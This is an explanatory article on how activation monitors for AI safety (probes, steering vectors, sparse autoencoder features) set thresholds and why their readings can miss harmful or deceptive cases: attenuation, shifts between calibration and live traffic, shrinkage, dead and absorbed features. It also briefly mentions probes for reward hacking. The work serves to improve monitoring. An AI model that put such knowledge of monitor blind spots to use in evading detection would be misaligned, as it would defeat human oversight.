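# Measurement bias in activation readouts used for AI safety monitoring

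## What does an activation monitor read, and how is its threshold set?

An activation monitor is a program that reads the numbers inside a language model while the model runs, reduces them to a single score, and raises an alarm when the score reaches a threshold. Developers build these monitors to detect deception, requests for help with cyberattacks or weapons, and other conduct that the text alone may not reveal. A monitor's readings can be biased. They can be too low or too high, or differ by a constant amount from what they were when the threshold was chosen. To tell which of these errors are harmless and which let dangerous cases through, one has to know what the monitor measures and how its threshold was set.

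A few years ago such monitors were mostly a research proposal. *Activation Monitoring*, a 2024 paper, reported that simple ones were competitive with strong text classifiers in accuracy and false alarms. By late 2026 the large developers were using them. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as "Layer 0" of its internal monitoring system, ahead of a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent. At Google DeepMind, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) write in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that their findings informed the misuse probes now running in user-facing versions of Gemini. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a defence at Anthropic that uses a linear probe as its first stage and that they tested in the background on production traffic. Smaller teams also have tools, such as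 the open-source library presented in *Undercurrent* (Khatri, 2026), which runs probes during live generation and can abort a request before the next word appears.

One attraction of activation probes is their low cost. Kramár and colleagues point out that having a second language model check every exchange can double the bill. A probe adds almost nothing because the monitored model has already computed the activations. In a 2025 post on its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic reported that linear probes performed about as well as a separate classifier 2% of the size of the monitored model. Probes also give access to the model's internal state, which matters because a text-only monitor misses any reasoning the model doesn't write down. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that newer models do more of their thinking this way. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance,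 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without spelling out its reasoning.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. The lists pass through a stack of layers, each of which recomputes every list using the tokens that came before. The list at one token and one layer is an activation, written h below. With 4,000 entries per list, a 500-token prompt produces two million numbers at a single layer. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes activations as rich in information but opaque to a human reader, so a monitor needs a rule for condensing them. Kramár and colleagues read one layer from the middle of the model. Cunningham and colleagues also describe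 probes that join the activations of several layers into one longer list.

The rules in common use rely on the empirical finding that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine, 2026) illustrates this with grammar, using a model's activation at the last token of "The keys on the table". If a certain weighted sum of the activation's entries is above some cutoff when the subject is plural and below it when the subject is singular, that sum measures grammatical number. A safety monitor applies the same method to "harmful" or "deceptive".

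### Three instruments

A linear probe is exactly such a weighted sum:

r = w · h + b

Here w is a list of weights as long as h, the dot means "multiply entry by entry and add up", and b is a constant. Developers collect texts that people have labelled harmful or benign, record the activations, and adjust w and b until σ(r) = 1/(1 + e^(−r)) is near 1 for the harmful texts and near 0 for the benign ones. The function σ converts readings to numbers between 0 and 1 and preserves their order, so a threshold on r and the matching threshold on σ(r) flag the same cases. Levine warns that a successful probe may have learned to detect something merely correlated with the property.

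A steering vector starts from the averages of the two classes:

v = μ₁ − μ₀,  r = v · h / ‖v‖

The first average, μ₁, comes from examples that have the property and μ₀ from examples that lack it; ‖v‖ is the length of v. Researchers use these vectors mainly to change behaviour, adding v to the activations to push the model towards the property. Projection, the second formula, measures how far an activation already lies in the direction of v. Levine cites work by Arditi and colleagues on several open chat models in which a single direction predicts whether the model will refuse a request, and adding or subtracting that direction switches refusal on or off. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026), a research post from a company that sells interpretability tools, applies the same method to reward hacking, where a model games the measure of success instead of doing the task.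 Its direction came from simple synthetic code examples.

Algebraically, the projection is a linear probe with b set to zero. Its direction is the difference of means, which runs straight from one class average to the other. Fitting a probe also takes account of how widely activations scatter around those averages. Ignoring the scatter makes the difference of means quick to compute, but it sometimes separates the two classes less well than a fitted probe.

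Sparse autoencoders address a crowding problem. A model appears to represent many more concepts than its activations have dimensions, so the directions cannot all stand at right angles, and a reading along one picks up some of its neighbours. Levine draws five directions in a plane, 72 degrees apart. When two adjacent features are both active at strength 1, projecting onto either of them returns 1.31. A sparse autoencoder tries to explain each activation as a sum of only a few directions, which it learns from a large sample of activations. In its standard form it has an encoder and a decoder:

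f = ReLU(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec f + b_dec

The encoder produces f, a long list of feature strengths, and ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. The decoder rebuilds an approximation ĥ of the activation by adding up the learned directions, each multiplied by its strength. Training makes the following quantity small:

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σ fᵢ

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second, the sparsity penalty, increases with the total strength, and λ sets its weight. As a result, most strengths are zero for any given activation. The penalty also reduces the strengths that remain, an effect called shrinkage.

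A monitor then reads the strength fᵢ of a feature that someone has linked to a harmful theme. *LLMSymGuard* (Aswal and Hudelot, 2025) did this with a small Llama model. Only 473 of the 8,192 features in its autoencoder fired appreciably, and 339 of those responded to boilerplate, such as an opening that all the prompts shared. That left 134 for the guardrail.

### From many tokens to one score

All three instruments give one reading per token. The decision to block or escalate applies to a whole prompt or response, so the monitor has to pool the readings. Taking the mean over all tokens is simple and stable, but it dilutes a short harmful passage. If 20 tokens in a prompt of 10,000 read +5 and the rest read −1, the mean is −0.99, almost the same as for a harmless prompt. The maximum would be +5, but with that method a single anomalous token can cause a harmless text to be flagged. A monitor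 can also read only the last token, on the assumption that the model has by then gathered what matters from the earlier text. This makes the result depend on whichever token comes last.

Designers often compromise between averaging a probe's readings over a whole response and taking the highest one. Cunningham and colleagues average the readings over a sliding window of consecutive tokens during training, so that a high score requires the readings to stay high for a stretch. One of the designs that Kramár and colleagues tested computes a weighted average within each window of ten tokens and then takes the highest average. A monitor that can interrupt a response partway through behaves like a maximum, even if its designers describe it differently, because the first reading to reach the threshold triggers it.

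The pooling rule is part of the monitor, just as the probe's weights are. A threshold chosen for mean scores is not valid for maximum scores, even if the probe and layer are the same.

### Setting the threshold

Operators usually set the threshold using only benign examples. They choose what share of benign examples the monitor may flag, score a calibration set of them, and set the threshold so that the chosen share of scores falls at or above it. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (Shire and Kim, 2026) uses a target of 1%.

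With 1,000 benign prompts the arithmetic is short. Score them all and sort the scores from highest to lowest. One percent of 1,000 is ten, so the threshold goes at the tenth-highest score. Say that score is 2.3 and no two prompts tie. Ten prompts score 2.3 or more and set off the alarm; the other 990 pass. (If the software flags only scores strictly above the threshold, it has to sit a hair lower, between the tenth and the eleventh.)

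The other 990 scores could be rearranged below that line without moving it, so the threshold is less certain than it looks. If an operator set the threshold many times, each time using 1,000 fresh prompts from the same population, the true share of benign prompts flagged would fall between about 0.5% and 1.7% in 95% of repetitions. Stricter targets need more data. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds of some of their text classifiers to refuse 0.1% of conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot exchanges. At that rate, a threshold set on 1,000 prompts would depend on a single prompt. The prompts used to set a threshold are also a poor test of it, because they meet the target by construction. Shire and Kim therefore set the threshold on one part of their benign prompts and tested it on the rest, repeating the division 1,000 times.

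Kramár and colleagues chose the threshold that minimised a weighted sum of errors on validation data, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. This method balances the two kinds of error but does not guarantee a particular false alarm rate. Aswal and Hudelot set each feature's threshold at a high quantile of its strengths, or at the mean plus a few standard deviations, over a training set of red-teaming prompts. This does not guarantee a particular false alarm rate either. Their best-balanced rule blocked 78.8% of the harmful test prompts and 21.6% of the safe ones.

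### Measuring what the threshold does

Those last two percentages matter most for a working monitor. The false positive rate (FPR) is the share of benign cases that the monitor flags. The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of harmful cases that it flags, and the false negative rate is the share of harmful cases that it misses, or one minus the TPR. If 200 harmful prompts go through the monitor in the example above and 150 score at least 2.3, the TPR is 75% and the false negative rate is 25%. The FPR and TPR at the threshold in use are together called the operating point.

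Operators insist on low false positive rates because harmful prompts are rare. If a service receives a million prompts a day and 100 of them are harmful, a monitor with a 75% detection rate and a 1% false positive rate catches 75 of the harmful prompts and also flags about 10,000 harmless ones.

An FPR also depends on the benign cases used to measure it. Kramár and colleagues tested a mean-pooled linear probe that flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts and, at the same threshold, 11% of legitimate cybersecurity questions that resembled attacks. An operator who calibrates on general chat and then serves security engineers should expect an FPR closer to 11%.

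Researchers often summarise a monitor's performance with AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen harmful case scores above a randomly chosen benign one, with ties counting half. A value of 1 means perfect ranking and 0.5 means guessing. AUROC involves no threshold, since it only compares cases with each other, and it gives most of its weight to false positive rates that no operator would tolerate. A monitor with a high AUROC can therefore still miss many harmful cases at a usable threshold. If benign and harmful scores both follow bell curves of equal width and the AUROC is 0.957, a threshold with a 5% false positive rate catches 78% of harmful cases, and one with a 1% rate catches 54%. Detection can be lower with real scores. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) reports monitors with the same AUROC on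 one benchmark that detected 64% of positive cases at a threshold set in advance for a 5% false positive rate.

### Two meanings of "calibrated"

The word "calibrated" causes confusion here because it has two meanings. In statistics, it usually means that predicted probabilities match observed frequencies. For example, about 80% of the prompts to which a calibrated probe assigns a probability of 0.8 are harmful. In work on monitors, it often means that a threshold produces the false positive rate its operator intended.

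A monitor can have calibrated probabilities without a controlled false-alarm rate, or the reverse. Doubling every reading r turns a stated probability of 0.73 into 0.88, so probabilities that used to match the observed frequencies no longer do. If the operator also doubles the threshold, the monitor flags exactly the same prompts as before, and its false-alarm rate does not change. Conversely, a probe may give calibrated probabilities on a test set that is half harmful, but flagging everything above 0.5 does not hold the false-alarm rate to a chosen level. On live traffic, where perhaps one prompt in ten thousand is harmful, the probabilities will also be much too high.

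When a monitor blocks or escalates prompts, its threshold determines which ones. The false positive rate at that threshold depends only on benign scores, so an operator can set and check the rate without harmful examples, and it doesn't change when the share of harmful traffic does. But the rate doesn't measure how many harmful prompts the monitor misses. If every harmful score fell below the threshold and benign scores stayed the same, the monitor would still flag the intended 1% of benign prompts but catch no harmful ones.

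## Which errors in a reading cause missed detections?

A monitor misses a harmful case when the reading falls below the threshold, so an error causes a miss only if it lowers the reading from above the threshold to below it. Many errors don't do this. For example, if every reading is off by the same large amount, the monitor will still flag the right cases, provided the operator set the threshold using readings with the same error.

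### Biased against what?

A reading can be "too low" only relative to a correct value. One candidate is the true strength of the feature, meaning how much deception or harmful intent the activation contains. Researchers know that value only in toy models, where they build the activations themselves. In Levine's drawing of five directions in a plane, both active features had strength 1 by construction, so a projection of 1.31 was 31% too high. Nobody has such a figure for a deployed language model, because people can label a prompt as harmful but can't tell from the label how strong the feature should be.

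It is more useful to compare a reading with the one the same case gave, or would have given, when the operator set the threshold. Medical statisticians make a similar distinction. In *Impact of predictor measurement heterogeneity across settings*, Luijken, Groenwold and colleagues (2019) studied models that predict disease from measurements such as body weight or blood glucose. They use "measurement error" for the gap between a rough measurement and a more exact one, and "measurement heterogeneity" for a difference in how two settings measure the same thing. In their simulations, they fitted a model on 2,000 cases and tested it on 2,000 others, repeating this 10,000 times for each scenario. When both sets contained the same amount of random error, the average AUROC was 0.700 in each and the predicted probabilities stayed accurate. When the test cases had noisier measurements than the original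 ones, AUROC fell from 0.745 to 0.655 and the probabilities became much too extreme. They concluded that the change in measurement made the probabilities inaccurate, rather than measurement error itself.

If a monitor always reports 80% of the proper reading, an operator who calibrates on its output will set the threshold at 1.86 instead of 2.33. A case with a proper reading of 2.5 will be reported as 2.0 and still trigger the alarm. Shrinkage in a sparse autoencoder would therefore not harm a monitor if it reduced every feature strength by the same percentage, on every input, before and after calibration.

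### Shift, rescaling and attenuation

Write s for the reading a case gave at calibration and s′ for its reading in use. A shift adds the same amount to every reading:

s′ = s + c

A rescaling multiplies every reading by the same positive factor:

s′ = a · s

Attenuation is any change that brings benign and harmful readings closer together relative to their spread, so that the two classes overlap more. This can happen when harmful cases produce a weaker signal or when random noise enters the readings of both classes.

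The following example shows how differently these errors affect detection. Benign readings follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and harmful readings follow one with mean 3 and the same standard deviation. A threshold of 2.33 flags 1% of benign cases and catches 75% of harmful ones. The table shows the results when the readings change but the threshold does not, and then the detection rate after the operator resets the threshold to flag 1% of benign cases again.

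| Change in the readings | FPR at 2.33 | TPR at 2.33 | TPR after re-setting | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1% | 75% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All shrink by 20% | 0.2% | 54% | 75% | 0.983 |
| All fall by 0.5 | 0.2% | 57% | 75% | 0.983 |
| Harmful mean falls to 2.4 | 1% | 53% | 53% | 0.955 |
| Noise with standard deviation 0.75 enters all readings | 3.1% | 71% | 53% | 0.955 |

Shrinking every reading by 20% moves the harmful mean from 3 to 2.4, barely above the threshold, so little more than half of the harmful cases exceed it. Subtracting 0.5 from each reading moves the mean to 2.5, with a similar result. Both errors move the benign readings too, so lowering the threshold to 1.86 for the rescaling, or 1.83 for the shift, completely restores the original operating point.

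Weakening only the harmful signal lowers detection by about as much but leaves the benign readings unchanged. An operator who recalibrates on benign prompts therefore gets the same threshold of 2.33, and detection doesn't improve. Returning to 75% detection would take a threshold of 1.73, which flags 4.2% of benign cases. Added noise is more misleading because, at the old threshold, the monitor catches almost as many harmful cases as before but produces three times the false alarms. When the operator raises the threshold to 2.91 to stop the extra false alarms, detection drops to 53%.

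One formula covers every row of the table. If the two bell curves have equal width σ and means μ₀ and μ₁, the detection rate at a threshold that flags 1% of benign cases is

TPR = Φ(d − 2.33),  d = (μ₁ − μ₀) / σ

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. A shift adds c to both means, and the subtraction removes it. A rescaling multiplies the top and bottom of the fraction by a, which cancels. Attenuation reduces d, from 3 to 2.4 in both of the table's last two rows, and no choice of threshold changes d.

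A change to a reading counts as rescaling only if signal and noise change together. In simulations, Luijken and colleagues halved the true value's contribution to a measurement without changing the size of the instrument's random error, and AUROC fell from 0.700 to 0.635. This counts here as attenuation, even though the true value's contribution was multiplied by a constant. The same problem arises for an activation monitor if a model expresses a concept at half strength while unrelated activity stays the same.

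The direction of the error also matters. Adding 0.5 to every reading in the example raises detection to 88% and the false positive rate to 3.4%, so readings that are too high cause false alarms rather than missed cases. Shrinkage pulls readings towards zero, so it can raise or lower them depending on where zero lies, which in a linear probe is set by the constant b. If benign readings centre on −6 and harmful ones on −3, the threshold for a 1% false positive rate is −3.67. Shrinking every reading by 20% then raises both classes, giving 94% detection and an 8% false positive rate. Sparse autoencoder strengths are never negative, so shrinkage can only lower them.

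### Bias that differs between inputs

A single threshold can offset only one size of error. Suppose half of a monitor's traffic follows the original example, and the other half, perhaps in another language, reads 0.5 lower for benign and harmful cases alike. Suppose also that nothing changes after calibration. An operator who calibrates on the mixture sets the threshold at 2.15 and gets the intended 1% false positive rate overall, but the monitor catches 80% of harmful cases in the first group and only 64% in the second. The operator can't see this problem from the overall false positive rate, because it is the average of 1.6% in the first group and 0.4% in the second.

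Real groups of users can differ by a comparable amount. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of 10,000 opening messages from WildChat. Those thresholds flagged between 2.0% and 3.6% of messages from LMSYS-Chat-1M, another public collection of chatbot conversations. Flagging 1% of the LMSYS messages required higher thresholds, which flagged 0.2% to 0.5% of the WildChat messages. Of the 344 requests used to count misses, a linear probe missed 270 at its WildChat threshold and 326 at its higher LMSYS threshold.

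Missed detections can come from calibration readings that were too high as easily as from live readings that are too low. If an operator calibrates on benign prompts that resemble attacks and then serves ordinary users, the monitor will raise few false alarms but miss more attacks than it needs to. Choosing a harder calibration set therefore weakens detection, even though it looks cautious.

### Why AUROC stays the same

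AUROC depends only on how often a random harmful reading S₁ beats or ties with a random benign reading S₀. Let h be any strictly increasing function, so that a larger input always gives a larger output. Then

S₁ > S₀ exactly when h(S₁) > h(S₀)

and S₁ = S₀ exactly when h(S₁) = h(S₀). Every comparison between a harmful and a benign case comes out as it did before, so AUROC cannot change. A shift, h(s) = s + c, is strictly increasing, and so is a rescaling, h(s) = a · s with a above zero. Neither can affect AUROC, whatever the shape of the two distributions. The bell curves in the example play no part in the proof.

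Darmon, Sinha and colleagues (2026) give this proof in *proxymate*, which describes a framework Meta uses to check measurements that stand in for slower or costlier ones. They also draw the converse conclusion that if a score ranks cases badly, no recalibration that preserves their order will help, and the remedy is to retrain or replace whatever produces the score.

Two conditions in the proof matter for monitors. First, the function must be strictly increasing. ReLU isn't, and cases it ties at zero stay tied under any later threshold. Second, the same function must apply to every reading. In the two-group example, only half of the traffic is shifted, so AUROC over the mixture can change. It falls from 0.983 to 0.980, which few people would notice, while the share of harmful cases missed in the affected group rises from 25% to 36%.

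A stable AUROC is weak evidence that a threshold still works. Shire and Kim measured a model update in which detection at the old threshold fell by half while AUROC changed by less than 0.005. Conversely, Gao constructed an example in which AUROC fell while the monitor became more useful at a 10% false-alarm budget.

Ben-Ami, Cohen and Baskin (2026), in *Have I Seen Enough?*, report an extreme case from outside safety monitoring. They trained a probe on a video question-answering model to detect whether the footage shown so far contains the evidence needed for an answer, then applied it to a new benchmark without changing its weights or threshold. The probe ranked the new cases almost as well as the original ones, with an AUROC of 0.748 compared with 0.783. At the old threshold, however, it classified 99.3% of the new cases as positive, when only 13% were.

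Choosing a threshold on the new benchmark raised accuracy from 0.138 to 0.868, but answering "no" every time would have scored 0.869. When one class is rare, accuracy mostly reflects how often a monitor gives the common answer. A monitor that never raised an alarm would have excellent accuracy on live traffic while missing every positive case, so true and false positive rates are better measures.

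### A test with known distortions

It is hard to tell which distortion is affecting a real monitor. In *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, Varshney (2026) deliberately applied each distortion to artificial data. Quantization motivated the study. It stores a model's weights with fewer bits so that the model costs less to run. Researchers often fit a probe on the full-precision model, and operators then serve the quantized one. Some quantization methods introduce constant offsets, so a shift is a realistic possibility.

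The data consisted of 1,200 cases with 64 numbers each. Before any distortion, the AUROC was 0.8037 and the accuracy was 0.735. A large shift left the AUROC unchanged, but accuracy at the old threshold dropped to 0.550, close to guessing. Varshney also weakened the activations along the direction that carried most of the probe's signal. At 60% of the original strength, the AUROC was 0.759 and the accuracy was 0.675. At 30%, they were 0.670 and 0.579. This attenuation did not simply rescale the score, because the score also drew on other directions, which kept their full strength.

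Re-setting the threshold recovered 91% of the accuracy lost to the large shift, but only 17% of the loss from the milder attenuation and 37% from the more severe one, measured against a newly trained probe's accuracy on the same distorted data. It recovered 43% of the loss from a shift and an attenuation together.

In theory, re-setting the threshold should undo a shift entirely, and the data fit that better than the 91% recovery suggests. Re-estimating the threshold on the undistorted data also lowered accuracy slightly, from 0.735 to 0.719, which is exactly what the re-set monitor scored after the shift. The missing 9% therefore comes from re-estimating the threshold, not from any lasting damage by the shift.

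The experiment also compared each case's new score with its old one. Under a shift, the points lay exactly on a line with slope 1. Under the two attenuations, the slope fell to 0.69 and 0.45, and the points scattered around the line. A pure rescaling would give a slope other than 1 with no scatter. Slope and scatter together can distinguish changes that AUROC does not, but the same inputs must be scored before and after the change.

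Varshney states that constructed distortions show what a statistic can detect, not how often each failure occurs in practice. The recovery percentages also depend on the sizes chosen for the distortions and on the use of accuracy as the measure. They are good evidence that the remedies differ, but an operator cannot use them to predict how much detection a re-set will restore.

### Noise in training and regression dilution

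Noise can also affect a probe while developers are training it. Statisticians have known the effect since 1904 as attenuation or regression dilution: noise in an input flattens the slope of a fitted line. Suppose an outcome rises by β for each unit of a true quantity X, but the analyst can only measure W = X + noise. The noise scatters the points sideways and leaves their heights alone, so the best line through them is less steep. For a straight-line fit with independent noise,

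fitted slope = β · σ_X² / (σ_X² + σ_noise²)

where σ_X² is the variance of the true quantity and σ_noise² that of the noise. The fraction is called the attenuation factor. If the noise varies as much as the signal, it equals 0.5 and the fitted slope is half the true one.

More data does not correct the flattening caused by noisy readings, because each new reading is as noisy as the old ones. A more flexible model does not correct it either. In *Why Machine Learning Models Systematically Underestimate Extreme Values II*, Ting (2025) trained a small neural network on 1,000 examples of a straight-line relationship with noisy inputs. The network compressed its predictions towards the average by the same factor as an ordinary linear fit. Noise in the labels adds scatter to a linear fit but does not flatten it.

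In a safety probe, X corresponds to the strength of the property, and the noise is everything else that moves the activation in the same direction, such as overlapping features or the topic of the text. The formula is only approximate here because most probes are logistic regressions, and *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* explains that the bias in logistic regression has no exact expression. The attenuation factor is a fair approximation when the noise is small or the effect of the input is small to moderate. A probe that separates its classes well has a large effect, so the factor is at best a rough guide to its bias.

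If dilution multiplies all of a probe's weights by the same factor, the threshold already accounts for it, because the calibration readings were scaled the same way. The flatter slope is also the right one for predicting from equally noisy inputs, and steepening it to match the true relationship would make the probabilities too extreme. *Regression dilution bias* (Berglund, 2012) likewise describes situations in which correcting for the effect is inappropriate. The underlying noise still lowers detection at any given false positive rate because it widens the spread of readings in both classes, and correcting the slope does not fix this.

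Problems arise when the noise changes between training and use. In simulations by Luijken and colleagues, models fitted on noisy measurements ranked cases better when tested on cleaner ones, with AUROC rising from 0.655 to 0.745, but their predicted probabilities were not nearly extreme enough. A monitor's false positive rate would also fall, because less noise narrows the spread of benign readings and fewer of them reach the old threshold.

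When noise is uneven across the entries of an activation, training a probe with thousands of weights makes it rely less on the noisier entries. This rotates the probe's weight vector as well as shortening it, and the new direction suits the noisy data. If the noise later moves to other entries, the probe combines the entries in the wrong proportions, the classes overlap more, and the operator has to refit the weights. A probe that uses the difference of class means largely avoids this bias, because zero-mean noise averages out of μ₁ and μ₀ when there are enough examples. The noise still affects each individual reading the monitor uses to make a decision.

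## Why do sparse autoencoder features read too low, or not at all?

Sparse autoencoders are usually trained with a sparsity penalty, which makes their features read too low. Reducing a feature's activation slightly below its true strength lowers the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. For a monitor, this error is usually harmless when the signal is strong, but it can erase a weak signal completely.

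### Shrinkage in a single feature

Suppose an activation contains one feature at true strength g, and the autoencoder reports a strength a, which cannot be negative. The training objective given earlier, reconstruction error plus sparsity penalty, then becomes

(g − a)² + λa

The derivative with respect to a is −2(g − a) + λ, and setting it to zero gives

a = g − λ/2

as long as g is greater than λ/2. For any smaller g the best report is zero, because even a tiny positive strength adds more penalty than it removes error.

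With λ = 1, true strengths of 4, 1 and 0.4 read 3.5, 0.5 and 0. For the first, reporting the true 4 would give no error but a penalty of 4. Reporting 3.5 gives an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 3.5, for a lower total of 3.75.

Lowering the threshold can compensate for the missing half unit wherever the feature still fires. An operator who wants to flag true strengths of 2 or more can set the threshold at 1.5 and flag exactly those cases. This is the harmless shift described earlier, which calibration on benign readings corrects automatically.

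Shrinkage can erase weak signals entirely. Suppose every benign case has a true strength of 0.1 and every harmful case 0.4. Accurate readings would separate the two groups perfectly at a threshold of 0.25. If shrinkage reduces every reading to 0, the AUROC drops from 1 to 0.5 and no threshold separates the groups.

Pooling can also make the constant subtraction affect prompts unequally, so that changing the threshold no longer corrects for it. Suppose a feature has strength 4 on five tokens of one 100-token prompt and strength 0.8 on 25 tokens of another. The true mean is 0.2 for both. Subtracting half a unit from each active token reduces the means to 0.175 and 0.075, because the second prompt has more active tokens. A monitor that averages over tokens will therefore underrate harmful content that is faint and spread out. Taking the maximum instead lowers each prompt's score by the same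 half unit, provided the feature fires at all.

### What the derivation assumes

The formula is exact only if every feature's direction has length 1 and no two directions overlap. Developers enforce the first condition during training. Otherwise the autoencoder could halve every strength and double the length of every direction, which would lower the penalty without changing the reconstruction.

The second condition is false for real dictionaries, which have more directions than the activation has dimensions. When directions overlap, the amount of shrinkage depends on what else is active. Suppose two features both have strength 1 and λ is still 1. If their directions are at right angles, each reads 0.5. At 72 degrees apart, as in Levine's drawing, each reads 0.62, because their errors point partly the same way and add up, so the optimum has smaller errors. At 108 degrees, the errors partly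 cancel, and each feature reads only 0.28. In general, each reading falls short by λ/2 divided by (1 + cos θ), where θ is the angle between the directions. The same feature at the same true strength can therefore read differently in different texts, and a single threshold cannot correct for that.

The classical guarantees that a penalty of this kind selects the right features hold only if the inactive features do not resemble the active ones too closely. *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (Chaudhry, Yano and Monod, 2026) argues that dictionaries for language models necessarily violate this condition. It also points out that an autoencoder has to estimate the best feature strengths in a single pass, whereas the classical method searches for them separately for each input. A real encoder may therefore miss even the shrunken optimum.

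### Separating selection from measurement

*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2024) traces shrinkage to Tibshirani's 1996 work on the Lasso, a regression method that penalises the total size of its coefficients. It credits Wright and Sharkey (2024) with pointing out that sparse autoencoders have the same problem. Wright and Sharkey proposed learning one scale factor per feature after training to bring the strengths back up. In the one-feature example, though, restoring 3.5 to 4 takes a factor of 1.14, while restoring 0.5 to 1 takes a factor of 2. A single factor can therefore be right only on average, and it cannot restore a strength that has shrunk to zero.

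Two later designs removed the cause. An encoder has to decide which features are present, for which a sparsity penalty is useful, and then estimate how strong they are, for which the penalty is a source of bias. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, split the two tasks:

f = 1[gate > 0] · magnitude

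The first factor is 1 if the gate value is positive and 0 otherwise. A second calculation gives the magnitude, using the same directions with its own scale and offset. Training penalises only the gate. The researchers found that standard autoencoders produced reconstructions that were too short compared with the original activations, and increasingly so as the penalty grew. Gated autoencoders produced reconstructions of about the right length.

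The TopK autoencoder, from Gao and colleagues at OpenAI, has no sparsity penalty. At each token, its encoder keeps the k largest values and sets the rest to zero. Training minimises only reconstruction error, so nothing pushes the kept values down.

TopK creates a different problem for monitoring because a feature's reading depends on the strength of the other features. With k = 32, a feature at strength 2 reads 2 if it is the 30th strongest at that token and 0 if it is the 33rd. Gao and colleagues also tried replacing TopK after training with one fixed cutoff for all tokens. Reconstruction was equally good as long as the number of active features stayed below the k used in training. A fixed cutoff suits monitoring better because a feature's reading no longer depends on its rank.

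TopK can also leave features that never fire. Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of a dictionary could go dead during training without countermeasures. With countermeasures, 7% of the features were dead in their largest autoencoder, which had 16 million. Chaudhry and colleagues tested TopK without countermeasures on artificial data in which the true directions overlapped heavily. At typical settings, it lost more than 95% of its dictionary. Their own design keeps a penalty but reduces shrinkage by making the penalty small for regularly active features. It still lost about 41% of its dictionary.

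### The refinement test

Gao and colleagues tested for shrinkage in real dictionaries, where the true feature strengths are unknown, using a method with precedents in older work on sparse models. They ran the encoder, noted which features were active, and froze that selection along with the feature directions. Then they adjusted only the strengths of the active features to make the reconstruction as accurate as possible. If the penalty had suppressed the strengths, this adjustment should raise them. The strengths rose on average in standard autoencoders but showed no tendency to rise in TopK ones.

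*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, July 2026) repeated the test on a toy model that squeezes 32 known features into eight dimensions. Bal trained a standard and a TopK autoencoder, each with about four features active at a time, on the model's activations, then refitted the strengths on 5,000 fresh activations. Refitting removed 91% of the standard autoencoder's reconstruction error and raised its strengths by 22.5% on average. It removed 65% of the TopK autoencoder's error but lowered the average strength by only 0.05%.

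The evidence of shrinkage is the change in strength, not the improvement in error. Refitting cannot make the reconstruction worse, and it will reduce the error somewhat in any autoencoder whose encoder is imperfect. The TopK strengths were individually inaccurate but not systematically low. The 22.5% figure comes from a toy model at one penalty setting, so it does not indicate how much a deployed dictionary shrinks its readings.

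Correcting feature strengths does not undo all the effects of the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues froze the directions of a standard autoencoder and trained only a new scale and offset for each feature. This removed the shrinkage but closed only a small part of the reconstruction gap between standard and Gated autoencoders. They concluded that the Gated autoencoders' advantage comes mainly from learning better directions. A monitor built on a standard autoencoder may therefore read along a slightly wrong direction, which weakens the signal relative to the noise in a way that rescaling cannot fix.

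### Features that point the right way but never fire

Researchers often judge a dictionary by whether it contains a direction close to a known one. Bal's audit shows why such a match is weak evidence that a monitor will work. The toy model represented 22 of its 32 features well, and the better of two TopK autoencoders had a closely matching direction for all 22. For two of the 22, the matching feature never fired when the true feature was present, even though the directions were almost identical. In an autoencoder that Bal deliberately made worse, 17 of the 22 matches never fired.

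In the better autoencoder, the cause was that a crowded model can store two features on the same line, pointing in opposite directions. The usual matching test ignores the sign, so a single dictionary direction counts as a match for both. But the encoder passes only positive values, so the autoencoder's feature fires for one of the pair and reads zero for the other.

Steering does not expose the fault. Bal found five such pairs in which pushing activations along the matched direction changed the model's output as expected, while the reading stayed at zero. A team that validates a "deception" feature by steering with it has therefore not shown that the feature will fire when the model deceives. Bal also checked a published dictionary for GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, against 83 hand-written concepts. Only seven had a close match, and one of those never fired. Seven matches are too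 few to estimate how often this happens, but testing whether a feature fires on known positive examples takes very little work.

### Absorption

A feature can also fire on most of the cases it should cover but miss particular ones. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024) studied this in *A is for Absorption* using the first letter of a word, a property that anyone can check. In a dictionary for Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google, they found a feature that fires on words beginning with S but not on "short". A feature specific to that word fired instead. When they removed the "short" feature's component along the "starts with S" direction, the feature no longer affected the model's ability to name the first letter. The activation still contained the first-letter information, but the dictionary represented it through the "short" feature.

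Sparsity can favor merging two features that occur together into one. Suppose "starts with S" and "short" are directions of length 1 at right angles, each present at strength 1. An autoencoder can represent the word with two features at strength 1, for a total strength of 2, or with one feature halfway between them at strength √2, about 1.41. Both give a perfect reconstruction, but a penalty on strengths favors the single feature because its total strength is lower. TopK also favors it because it leaves room for another feature, so removing shrinkage does not prevent this merging.

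This happens whenever one concept implies another, as "short" implies "starts with S". Chanin and colleagues trained an autoencoder with four units on artificial data with four true features. It recovered all four when the features occurred independently. But when feature 1 appeared only alongside feature 0, the unit for feature 0 stopped firing whenever feature 1 was present.

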